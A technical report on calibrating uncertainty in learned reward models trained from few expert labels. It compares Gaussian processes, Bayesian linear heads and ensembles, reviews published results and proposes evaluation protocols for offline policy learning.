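A pass through a large network can take far more computation than anything else in the table. If a language model with 7 billion weights reads 50 tokens per step, one pass over an episode takes about 35 trillion multiply-adds, more than 100,000 times as many as the exact Gaussian process needs. Only the ensemble and Laplace-LoRA repeat or extend that pass. Laplace-LoRA becomes much slower still if the learner needs the variance of every step reward, because each variance requires its own gradient.

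The ensemble's variance estimate is also imprecise. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives its relative error as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ members, which is 71% for five. If the sampled rewards are roughly Gaussian, the same formula gives 14% for the ENN's 100 indices or for 100 pathwise draws.

### Checking the approximation

With 40 labels, the exact answer is available for any few hundred episodes. Choose 300 from the pool: 100 that resemble the labeled episodes, 100 at random and 100 that look least like anything labeled. Their exact means and variances take about 120 million kernel evaluations, well under a second of computation. Comparing only the variances would miss most of the error from random features, so compare the means as well. For one episode, the distance that Wilson and colleagues used, the 2-Wasserstein distance, is

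$$\sqrt{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2}.$$

In the example with 2,000 features and 40 unrelated labels, the mean of an unfamiliar episode is off by about 0.13 and the standard deviation by only 0.01. Variances estimated from samples also have sampling error, which can explain a variance 10% below the exact one with 100 draws but probably not with 2,000.

The next check is to plot each episode's ratio of posterior to prior variance against its distance from the nearest labeled episode. The ratio is more informative than the posterior variance alone because the sum kernel gives a higher prior variance to an episode whose steps are all alike. With a squared-exponential kernel, the exact ratio rises towards 1 with distance and stays there. A ratio that levels off well below 1, or falls again at large distances, is a sign of variance starvation, and doubling the number of random features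 should raise it. A linear head can fail this test even though its posterior is exact, because an episode far from every labeled one still gets a low ratio if its feature vector points in a direction that the labeled episodes already cover.

Too few inducing points cause the opposite error, making the variance too large near the labels. They also inflate the noise estimate, because the bound adds the approximation error to it, as Titsias shows. Fitting the exact model to the same 40 labels is a direct check, since its noise variance and log marginal likelihood should nearly match the sparse model's if there are enough inducing points.

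For Laplace-LoRA, the 40 by 40 formula gives the exact variance of the linearized model, which one can compare with the KFAC variance on the same 300 episodes. An epinet with nonlinear networks has no exact posterior to compare against, but retraining it with a different random prior at least shows how much of its variance depends on the prior.

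## Testing calibration against ensembles

Comparing an approximate posterior with the exact one shows whether the software computed it correctly, but even an exact posterior can be wrong about the expert if the lengthscale is poor or a feature is missing. A fair way to compare a Gaussian process, a Bayesian linear head and an ensemble is to have each predict labels it wasn't trained on.

### Five measures

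The held-out log likelihood is the log of the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to the expert's actual label. For a rating $y$, with a predicted mean $\mu$ and a predicted variance $s^2$ that includes the noise variance, it is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

If the model predicts 0 and the expert's rating is 1, the log likelihood is −1.4 for a predicted standard deviation of 1, −2.3 for 4, and −7.5 for 0.25. Too much confidence therefore lowers the log likelihood far more than too little.

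Interval coverage is the fraction of held-out ratings that fall inside the model's intervals. A 90% interval runs from $\mu - 1.645s$ to $\mu + 1.645s$ and should contain about 90% of the held-out ratings. Coverage is easy to interpret, but a model can reach the right coverage by giving every episode the same wide interval.

Success marks and comparisons need measures for probabilities. The expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and what happened:

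$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\big|.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If half of all episodes succeed, a model that always predicts 0.5 has an expected calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.25. A model that predicts 0.9 or 0.1, and is right nine times out of ten, is equally well calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.09.

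The last measure is the correlation between the predicted variance and the squared error. A pessimistic rule needs larger variances where the errors are larger, which this correlation tests directly.

### Why the correlation can't reach 1

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, prove that this correlation can't exceed $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577, even for a perfectly calibrated model, if its errors are Gaussian. A large variance makes a large error likely, but many errors will still be small by chance.

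In a perfectly calibrated model, the squared error is $VZ^2$, where $V$ is the predicted variance and $Z$ is an independent standard normal number. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the predicted variances divided by their mean. Working out the covariance gives a correlation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c^2}{2+3c^2}},$$

which approaches 0.577 only when $c$ is very large. Suppose half the test episodes have a variance of 0.09 and half 0.93, like the rated and unrated episodes in the linear-head example. The best possible correlation is then 0.41. If all the variances are within about 10% of each other, it is 0.07. A low correlation can therefore mean that the test episodes were all about equally uncertain.

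Menet and colleagues trained an ensemble of policies, each of which implies a reward function. On three molecule-design tasks, they measured correlations of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47 between variance and error, which they describe as near-optimal calibration. The correlations show that the variances tended to be larger where the errors were larger. But multiplying every variance by 100 would leave the correlations unchanged, so they can't show that the variances were the right size.

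### Leaving out one rating at a time

With only 40 labels, setting some aside for testing is expensive. The leave-one-out check for the linear head, which needs no refitting, works for any Gaussian process. Let $C = K_R + \sigma_n^2 I$ be the covariance matrix of the ratings and $M$ their prior means. The other 39 ratings then give rating $i$ a predicted mean and variance of

$$\mu_{-i} = y_i - \frac{[C^{-1}(y-M)]_i}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}, \qquad s_{-i}^2 = \frac{1}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

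The formulas work because each diagonal entry of an inverse covariance matrix is the reciprocal of one variable's variance given all the others. This variance already includes the noise.

The earlier ratings were −1 at $x=0$ and +1 at $x=2$. Predicting the second from the first gives a mean of −0.12 and a variance of 1.08. The error is 1.12, or 1.08 standard deviations, which is not unusual.

The leave-one-out formulas omit a rating, but that rating has still influenced the hyperparameters, which the software fitted to all 40 ratings. Refitting them 40 times, each time without one rating, removes this leak and takes seconds for a Gaussian process with a few hyperparameters. With a deep kernel, the network also needs retraining each time. Ensembles have no such formulas, so leaving out each rating in turn takes 200 training runs for an ensemble of five.

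Near-duplicate episodes also limit what leave-one-out tests can check. Suppose the 40 episodes come from four versions of the agent, ten from each. Rewards have a correlation of 0.9 within a version and 0 between versions, the amplitude is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The prediction for a left-out rating has a standard deviation of 0.47, because nine similar episodes remain. Predictions for a fifth version of the agent would have a standard deviation of 1.05, and the test never checks predictions with that much uncertainty.

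Leaving out a whole version at a time does. If $B$ is the set of left-out ratings, their joint prediction errors and the covariance matrix of those errors are

$$\big([C^{-1}]_{BB}\big)^{-1}[C^{-1}(y-M)]_B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big([C^{-1}]_{BB}\big)^{-1}.$$

The ten errors within a version are strongly correlated, so this is closer to four tests than to 40.

### How little 40 labels can verify

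If a 90% interval is correct, the fraction of 40 ratings that it covers has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{40}} \approx 0.047.$$

With 40 ratings, any observed coverage from about 0.81 to 0.99 is consistent with a true coverage of 90%, so between 33 and 39 of the ratings can fall inside the interval. An interval that really covers only 80% would contain at least 33 of them 44% of the time. Narrowing the range to two percentage points either side of 90% would take about 860 ratings, or almost 1,000 hours of an expert's time at 68 minutes each. The standard error is slightly larger with leave-one-out predictions because their errors aren't independent.

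The log likelihood uses the size of each error and not just whether it falls inside an interval, but 40 labels are still only enough to detect large calibration errors. A model whose standard deviations are half the correct size scores about 32 units of log likelihood below the correct model over 40 ratings, a gap that is easy to detect. If the standard deviations are 20% too small, the expected gap is 2.3 units with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the overconfident model will fairly often score better than the correct one.

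With 40 labels, the expected calibration error is close to useless. In ten bins of four success labels each, a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1 would still have an average error of about 0.16. Correlations are also noisy. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.16, so a measured value of 0.3 is barely distinguishable from zero.

Label noise makes calibration even harder to test, because comparing predictions with the expert's ratings tests the total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part alone. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the reward of a held-out episode has a true posterior variance of 0.1. A model that reports 0.025 has an epistemic standard deviation half the correct size, but its 90% intervals still cover 89% of ratings. Detecting the error would take more than 2,000 independent ratings. Tests that score each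 success mark separately also miss errors shared between episodes, which only tests of joint predictions reveal.

### Calibrated predictions from a poor ensemble

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found this gap between total and epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble. They copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all of its weights on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The full training set had 92,858 comparisons, and each copy ignored a random half of them. The main model had 417 million weights.

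The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members did not help to choose which comparisons to label. The ensemble acquired 4,096 labels, each time picking the most informative of 16 random candidates. Over five training runs, none of the three selection rules tested was significantly better than random choice.

Measuring an ensemble's error requires the correct probabilities, which human labels don't provide. The researchers therefore trained an oracle model on the full dataset, sampled labels from its predictions, and trained new ensembles on a subset. They measured the error for each comparison as the divergence between the ensemble's probability and the oracle's. The rank correlation between that error and the ensemble's variance was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42.

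The 0.577 limit doesn't apply to rank correlations, but chance still keeps even a perfectly calibrated model from reaching 1. In the example with variances of 0.09 and 0.93, such a model has a rank correlation of 0.53. So 0.36 is better than it looks, though the failure to beat random selection suggests that the estimates weren't very useful.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same language model. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead, though the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained ensembles still shared some errors.

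### Four methods under one procedure

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares the common methods on the same data and with the same scoring. All of them start from an existing language model:

| Method | What the labels train | Source of the uncertainty | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 two-layer networks on frozen features | Spread of the 20 rewards | 32 billion weights |
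| Ensemble of adapters | 8 LoRA adapters | Spread of the 8 rewards | 4 billion |
| Dropout | The language model as a policy, whose probabilities imply a reward | Spread over 20 random masks | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on frozen features | Laplace posterior | 32 billion |

The researchers started from Qwen 3, a general-purpose language model in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of reward models of up to 8 billion weights already trained on about 26 million comparisons. They fitted each method to three datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000), and tested on RewardBench. They tuned every method's settings on UltraFeedback alone.

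Each method gives every answer an interval, the predicted reward plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Let $w$ be the accuracy, $CT$ the fraction of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and $CF$ the fraction that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

$$RS = \frac{CT}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + 0.2w}.$$

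For a model with 80% accuracy, $CT = 0.5$ and $CF = 0.05$ give a score of 0.46. Raising $CT$ to 0.6 and $CF$ to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.44, because wrong answers are rarer than correct ones and each confident wrong answer is penalized more.

The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings but worse than the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, so the researchers don't recommend any single method. Results also depended heavily on the starting model. The linear head and the ensemble did much better on the Skywork reward models than on general-purpose Qwen 3, where both scored worse than the adapters and dropout. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

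The four methods differed little in calibration. All had an expected calibration error below 0.1 on the two Qwen 3 models that the researchers examined most closely, which have 0.6 and 4 billion weights. One exception was the ensemble of small heads, whose probability bounds were much less reliable on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

The ranking score combines uncertainty with accuracy, so the head's good results only partly reflect the quality of its posterior. A model with 90% accuracy and no uncertainty would score 0.62, well above the 80%-accurate model with useful intervals. The researchers guard against this in part by discarding settings with poor calibration before ranking the rest.

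The score also treats the two intervals separately. Comparisons leave a constant in the rewards undetermined, so the intervals can overlap even when the model is nearly certain which answer is better. The researchers reduce this problem for the ensemble of small heads by penalizing rewards far from zero. A fairer score would use the standard deviation of the difference between the two rewards.

Anyone copying the linear head should also check its scale. To save computation, the researchers omit the weights $p(1-p)$ from the Hessian. These weights are at most 0.25, so omitting them treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is, and cuts the standard deviation by at least half in directions that the labels determine. The researchers then use intervals of half a standard deviation for this method, compared with two for the small heads and dropout. As printed, the Hessian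 also uses a different prior strength than training does. The training loss averages over the $n$ comparisons, but the Hessian sums over them, so the matching prior term would be $n\lambda I$ instead of $\lambda I$. With 40 labels, the printed term makes the prior variance 40 times as large, and this difference would dominate the reported uncertainty.

With 62,000 comparisons, a head on 512 features has about 120 labels per weight, whereas the running example has almost 13 weights per label. *RewardUQ* also evaluates only predictions. The researchers trained no policies because they wanted to judge the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning.

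### Episodes from a new policy

Held-out labels from the log test the reward model on episodes like those in the log. Policy training then searches for episodes with high predicted rewards, so it finds the model's rare overestimates.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right for 99% of the pool but overrates the other 1% by three points, and that true rewards have a standard deviation of 1. A random set of 40 labels contains none of the overrated episodes 67% of the time, so the model may look perfectly calibrated on every test. But about 86 of the 100 highest-scoring episodes in the pool would be overrated. A trained policy can exploit the model's errors further, since it can produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the pool.

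*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, published in October 2026, measures another effect of changing the policy. Its rewards are for partial solutions to mathematical and visual problems, and each one estimates the probability that the policy will go on to reach the right answer. If policy 1 produced the training labels and policy 2 is the one in use, the error of a prediction $r$ splits into two parts:

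$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two policies' true chances of success. If a strong policy would succeed 80% of the time from some point, a weak one 50%, and the model predicts 0.85, the error is 0.05 + 0.30. More labels from the strong policy can only remove the 0.05. An expert's rating of a finished episode doesn't have the second term, because the rating depends on what happened and not on who did it. The term reappears if someone trains a model to predict eventual success from each step.

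The method puts 20 reward heads on an 8-billion-parameter language model, each with its own fixed random network. Another network weights the heads by how well they explain held-out data, and a final step shifts weight towards heads that predict lower rewards. This is Bayesian only in a loose sense, because the weighting step raises the likelihood to the 20th power, which amounts to counting each data point 20 times. In the final step, if two equally reliable heads predict rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the lower one gets about 400 times the weight of the other.

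The training data came from VisualPRM400K, which has 16 attempts at completing each partial solution. The table gives the average Brier score over four benchmarks, with 1,000 partial solutions from each. Each prediction is scored against the fraction of 16 new attempts that succeeded, rather than a single outcome.

| Reward model | Tested with InternVL3-8B as the policy | Tested with Qwen3-VL-8B as the policy |
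|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.209 | 0.249 |
| BetaPRM, which predicts a Beta distribution | 0.225 | 0.264 |
| DreamPRM, which reweights the training data | 0.230 | 0.276 |
| Bayesian weighting of 20 heads | 0.173 | 0.221 |

The Bayesian model scores best in both columns, but the scores are poor overall. Always predicting 0.5 would score no worse than 0.25 on this measure, and two of the other methods score worse than that with the Qwen policy. A score of 0.173 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.42 in the predicted probability.

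Labels from the test policy helped more than the Bayesian weighting did. When the researchers relabeled the held-out fifth of the training data using attempts by InternVL3-8B, the test policy, the Bayesian model's Brier score fell from 0.173 to 0.123. Temperature scaling fitted to the same relabeled data scored 0.260. This is another reason for someone with 40 labels to save a few for episodes from the newly trained policy.

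The study reports no Brier score for a plain ensemble that averages the same kind of heads equally. It compares the plain and weighted ensembles only on choosing the best of 16 answers, where they reached 55.4% and 56.5% accuracy, respectively. So it is unclear how much of the gain in calibration came from the weighting and how much from having 20 heads.

### Testing with a simulated expert

These studies don't show which reward model is best calibrated at 40 labels. *RewardUQ* never trains on fewer than 62,000 comparisons, and Gleave and Irving used as few as 1,024 in their active-learning test. Neither study includes a Gaussian process, nor does the work on the Bayesian process reward model. The nearest small-data results come from other fields, such as the molecular tasks with 16 to 256 labels and the regression datasets on which an ordinary Gaussian process usually beat a variational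 Bayesian head.

Anyone with a pool of recorded episodes can run the missing comparison on their own data by borrowing the oracle idea:

1. Write a reward function that is plausible for the task, and use it to score all 20,000 episodes.
2. Pick 40 episodes the way the real ones were picked, and add noise to their scores that matches the expert's repeated ratings.
3. Fit the Gaussian process, the linear head and the ensemble to the same 40 noisy scores.
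4. Measure coverage, log likelihood and the variance–error correlation against the true scores of the other 19,960 episodes.
5. Repeat with about 100 different sets of 40 and several reward functions.

Repeating the runs matters more than enlarging the pool. All 19,960 errors in one run depend on the same 40 labels, so they tend to be correlated, and a single run can make a good method look badly calibrated. With frozen features, only training the ensembles is slow.

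The choice of reward functions can decide which method wins. If they are drawn from the Gaussian process's own prior, the Gaussian process will win, just as random networks favoured the epistemic networks on toy problems. A better mix would include a hand-written reward, one that depends on a single moment in the episode, and one that uses information missing from the 512 features. All three methods should predict the last one badly, so the useful comparison is whether their uncertainty is high enough to reflect their errors. To imitate a new policy, the 40 labeled episodes should come from older versions of the agent, and the measures should be computed only on episodes from the newest version.

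## Comparing the policies that result

A reward model is useful only for training a policy, and a better-calibrated model does not necessarily train a better one. Suppose a robot can fold a shirt neatly, fold it roughly or drop it, and two reward models predict the expert's ratings.

| Behaviour | Expert's rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neat fold | 8.0 | 7.0 ± 1 | 10.0 ± 0.1 |
| Rough fold | 6.5 | 7.3 ± 1 | 8.5 ± 0.1 |
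| Drop | 1.0 | 1.5 ± 1 | 3.0 ± 0.1 |

Model A's errors never exceed one standard deviation, while model B is always off by 20 standard deviations. But a policy trained on A folds the shirt roughly, and one trained on B folds it neatly. B's error is the same two points everywhere, so it doesn't change which behaviour scores highest.

### When the variance has no effect

A standard policy learner maximizes the expected return, where the return is the total reward of an episode. Because the return is a sum of step rewards, its average over the posterior equals the return under the posterior mean. A learner with a correct posterior and no more labels to request therefore needs only the mean. For example, multiplying a Gaussian process's signal variance and noise variance by 100 makes every posterior standard deviation ten times larger but leaves every posterior mean the same. A well-calibrated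 model would become underconfident, but the learned policy would not change.

Errors in the reward model also do no harm in places that no good policy visits. Lindner and colleagues trained a simulated swimming robot to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Their method found much better policies than the methods it was compared with. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, but it was more accurate where errors would have affected the choice of policy.

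Calibration matters once the variance affects training, either by lowering uncertain rewards or by choosing what to label.

### From a posterior to a training reward

Lindner and colleagues train their final policy on the posterior mean alone. To use the variance as well, one needs a rule that turns a distribution over rewards into a single number. Hahami and colleagues derive one for language models, where training usually maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference policy. They imagine an adversary who can replace the reward distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, but pays $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$ for the change. The reward in the worst case is

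$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

which equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ if $p$ is Gaussian. As $\beta$ grows, this approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest reward that $p$ allows, or the lowest prediction in an ensemble. The variance penalty that improved best-of-$n$ sampling with Laplace-LoRA has the same form, with a tunable $k$ in place of $1/(2\beta)$.

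A second derivation in the same paper gives the uncertainty term the opposite sign. It treats the policy as a Bayesian posterior, conditioned on the behaviour being optimal, and averages over the uncertain reward. The result is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty raises the reward. Bayesian reasoning therefore doesn't by itself imply pessimism. The minus sign in the first derivation comes from guarding against a reward model that may be wrong.

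With its coefficient fixed at $1/(2\beta)$, the pessimistic rule needs a posterior variance of the right scale, because a standard deviation that is twice too large makes the penalty four times too large. If the coefficient $k$ is tuned instead, dividing it by four cancels this error, so only the relative sizes of the variances matter. Hahami and colleagues suspect that the tuned coefficients in earlier work compensated for such errors.

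The shape of the distribution matters too. Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble predict a reward of 1 for an episode and the other two predict −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact rule gives −0.84, but the Gaussian formula gives −2.6, which is lower than any member's prediction.

The derivation assumes one reward per answer, so it doesn't carry over directly to 100 separate steps. In the earlier example, the errors in the step rewards are perfectly correlated and each has a standard deviation of 0.01. The episode's total reward then has a variance of 1, but the step variances add up to only 0.01, so a variance penalty applied at each step is 100 times too small. Subtracting a standard deviation at each step gives the right total penalty in this example, but the penalty would be ten times too large if the errors were independent.

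### A penalty on a linear reward

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a problem much like the running example, with a few labeled episodes and many unlabeled ones. They fit a linear reward to labeled steps and score every other step with

$$\hat r = \max\left\{\hat\theta \cdot \phi - \alpha\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi},\ 0\right\}, \qquad \Lambda = \nu I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

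With a noise variance of 1, the square root is the standard deviation from the Bayesian linear head, so the rule subtracts $\alpha$ standard deviations and never goes below zero. For $d$ features, $N_0$ labeled steps and rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the theory uses

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\nu} + r_{\max}\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + d\log\left(1 + \tfrac{N_0}{\nu d}\right)},$$

which makes the penalized reward a lower bound on the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$.

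With 512 features, this bound is too cautious to be useful. Even if the expert had rated all 4,000 steps of the 40 episodes and those steps were spread evenly over all directions, the penalty for a feature vector of length 1 would be about 12, the product of $\alpha \approx 34$ (for $\nu = r_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$) and a standard deviation of 0.34. No reward can exceed 1, so every step in the pool would get a reward of zero. Hu and colleagues point out that when labels are scarce, their rule reduces to the zero labels of Yu and colleagues.

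They also prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The bound has one term for the unknown dynamics, which shrinks as unlabeled episodes are added, and another for the unknown reward, which depends only on the labeled data. Under this bound, 20,000 unlabeled episodes can't make up for having only 40 labels.

Their experiments use a milder penalty. Ten networks predict each reward, and the software takes the lowest prediction and subtracts $k$ standard deviations, where $k$ is proportional to the drop in average predicted reward from the labeled data to the unlabeled data. If the 40 labeled episodes were a random sample of the pool, the drop and $k$ would both be close to zero.

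The table shows scores for two simulated robots, a one-legged Hopper and a two-legged Walker, each with 50 labeled episodes and 100,000 unlabeled steps. The first column describes the policy that produced the episodes. An expert scores 100.

| Labeled → unlabeled | Zero reward | Predicted reward | Penalized reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium → medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
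| Hopper, expert → random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper, random → expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker, medium → medium | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker, expert → random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker, random → expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

The penalized reward beat both the plain prediction and the true reward in all six rows, and it beat the true reward by a factor of six in the last. No reward model can be more accurate than the true reward, so these scores must partly reflect how the rewards interact with the learner. The 50 episodes also supplied about 50,000 step labels, which carry far more information than 40 episode ratings.

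### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for results like these in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline learning algorithms, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On many standard datasets the policies were still good, and sometimes better than those trained on the true rewards.

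Offline learners are pessimistic about actions that lead outside the recorded data, so they favour policies that stay within it for a long time. In many datasets, a recording ends when something goes wrong, such as a robot falling over. A policy that stays within the data for a long time therefore has to keep the robot upright, whatever the rewards are. In one Hopper dataset, an episode's score was almost proportional to its length.

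The effect was weaker when the recordings came from many different policies. On HalfCheetah, a running robot whose episodes all last 1,000 steps, training on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the data. As in HalfCheetah, the episodes in this report's example all have the same length (20,000 episodes of 100 steps), so the reward labels should matter. But if one competent policy had recorded all the episodes, almost any reward model would look good.

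Li and colleagues propose measuring this bias by training with all three wrong rewards and taking the worst result:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong reward still gives 80, the bias is 5. If it gives 5, the bias is 1.05, and the dataset is a much better test of reward models.

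### Ensembles against dropout

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran a similar check before comparing reward models. On 17 benchmark tasks, they trained policies with the true rewards, with zeros, and with the dataset's average reward at every step. On one Hopper dataset, the policy trained with a constant reward scored 1,193 and the one trained with the true reward scored 1,152. Training without the true rewards lost at least 20% of the achievable improvement on only five tasks. One of these, a kitchen task, scored 0.3 with either zeros or the true reward, though the scores are given to only one decimal place.

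On those five tasks, they compared two sources of uncertainty: an ensemble of networks with different random starts, and dropout on the last layer of a single network. They used each source to select pairs of recorded segments for comparison, by disagreement or by expected information gain. A program answered every comparison correctly using the true reward. They used 10 and 15 comparisons in the two mazes and 200 for HalfCheetah. The table gives average returns over three runs, scaled so that 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward and 0 matches a random policy.

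| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

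The ensemble beat dropout on all five tasks when both used disagreement. Shin and colleagues claim that ensemble disagreement also beat random pairs on all five, but in their results random pairs scored higher on traffic merging (110.1 against 89.0). With only three runs per cell, the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a difference.

Uncertainty affected these policies only through the choice of comparisons. The policy learner received a single reward for each step. With 40 fixed labels, the ensemble could keep its advantage only if its reward predictions were also better, which this experiment doesn't test separately. The savings from epistemic neural networks also depended on new labels.

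### Labels that separate candidate policies

Lindner and colleagues' method uses the posterior in a way that carries over to fixed labels. The return of a policy is $f \cdot r$, where $f$ records how often the policy visits each state and $r$ holds the rewards. If $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the rewards, the difference between two policies' returns has variance

$$(f_1 - f_2)^\top \Sigma\, (f_1 - f_2).$$

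In the food-collecting example, suppose the items' rewards are independent and each has a variance of 1. One route collects the cherry and the apple, and another collects the cherry and the corn. Each route's return has a variance of 2. The difference between the returns also has a variance of 2, because the cherry's reward cancels. An exact rating of the cherry halves the variance of each return but doesn't change the variance of the difference. An exact rating of the apple reduces the variance of the difference to 1.

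They compute these variances exactly with a Gaussian process when the labels are ratings of states or segments, and they treat comparisons as noisy differences in reward so that the same formulas apply. For larger problems, they train a neural network and apply a Laplace approximation to its last layer.

For the Gaussian process, the measure was regret after a program had supplied 20 ratings of short clips. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of that of a policy trained on the true reward.

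| How the method picks clips | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Largest uncertainty about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Separating policies, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Separating policies, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing clips by reward uncertainty alone did no better than choosing at random. The best version took about 40 hours, while the simpler methods took two or three. With 1,400 comparisons, the neural version learned faster on average over eight standard robot tasks, but did worse than random selection on a few, including HalfCheetah.

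Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, later tested these approaches with only ten comparisons per task and the same offline learner for each. Their own method chooses the pairs of segments on which an ensemble's estimates of future reward disagree most. The table gives average scores over ten robot-arm tasks (Meta-World) and six tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze (AntMaze).

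| Method | Meta-World | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, ensemble disagreement | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Preference Transformer, a standard neural reward model | 31.4 | 50.4 |
| The same with Hu and colleagues' penalty | 25.0 | 51.7 |
| Lindner and colleagues | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 65.3 | 56.8 |

The penalty lowered the Meta-World average only because of push-wall, where the score fell from 74.8 to 3.4. Without that task, the penalized version would be slightly ahead. Three of the paper's authors also wrote the paper that introduced the penalty, so they had little reason to make it look bad, although they were promoting a newer method.

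A more worrying result is that, with ten comparisons, a learned reward can easily do worse than a reward of zero. On the pushing task, a reward of zero scored 57.5, while the standard model scored 16.7, its penalized version 1.8, and Lindner and colleagues' method 30.7. Only the new method did better than a reward of zero, at 59.1.

Yang and colleagues lower the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, where the ensemble's estimates vary most. Over seven Meta-World tasks with randomly chosen comparisons, their method averages 58.1, while Hu and colleagues' penalty averages 46.6, about the same as the standard model's 45.8. Yang and colleagues' method needs only how the variances rank, not their exact values. *LEASE* (2024) generates extra comparisons with a learned model of the environment and keeps only those that the reward model predicts with high confidence and low variance.

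### One learned reward, two learners

The choice of policy learner can matter more than the reward model. Konyushkova and colleagues gave the same learned reward to two offline learners, CRR and D4PG. On all four robot-arm tasks, CRR performed nearly as well as it had with the true reward. D4PG learned no useful policy, although it had reached reasonable scores on two of the tasks with the true reward. The researchers suggest that CRR tolerates errors in the learned reward because it uses rewards only to weight the recorded actions it imitates.

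They also scored many reward models on identifying the successful steps in held-out episodes, and compared these scores with the returns of the resulting policies. The two correlated, but not closely enough to pick the best model in advance. Models with very high scores reliably led to good policies, but so did some low-scoring models on the insertion task. The held-out sets contained between 59 and 101 annotated episodes, more than the whole budget of 40.

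### A protocol for a fair comparison

*RewardUQ* stopped before policy training, and the studies that did train policies changed the queries, the reward model and the learner in different combinations. To find out whether a Gaussian process, a linear head or an ensemble gives better policies from 40 labels, one would need a simulator that knows the true return, and the following steps:

1. **Check that the rewards matter.** Train policies with the true reward, zeros, random rewards and negated rewards. If zeros come close to the true reward, use a more varied pool or another task.
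2. **Fix the inputs.** Give every reward model the same 512 features, with the same normalization, and the same 40 labels. Choosing new labels is a separate experiment.
3. **Draw the labels several times.** Ten different sets of 40 is a reasonable minimum.
4. **Train on the mean and on a penalized reward.** Each reward model trains one policy on its posterior mean and another on its pessimistic reward. The difference between the two shows what the variance contributes.
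5. **Use two policy learners.** One should stay close to the recorded actions and the other should rely more heavily on the rewards.
6. **Measure the true return** of every policy on new episodes, next to the policies trained on the true reward and on zeros.

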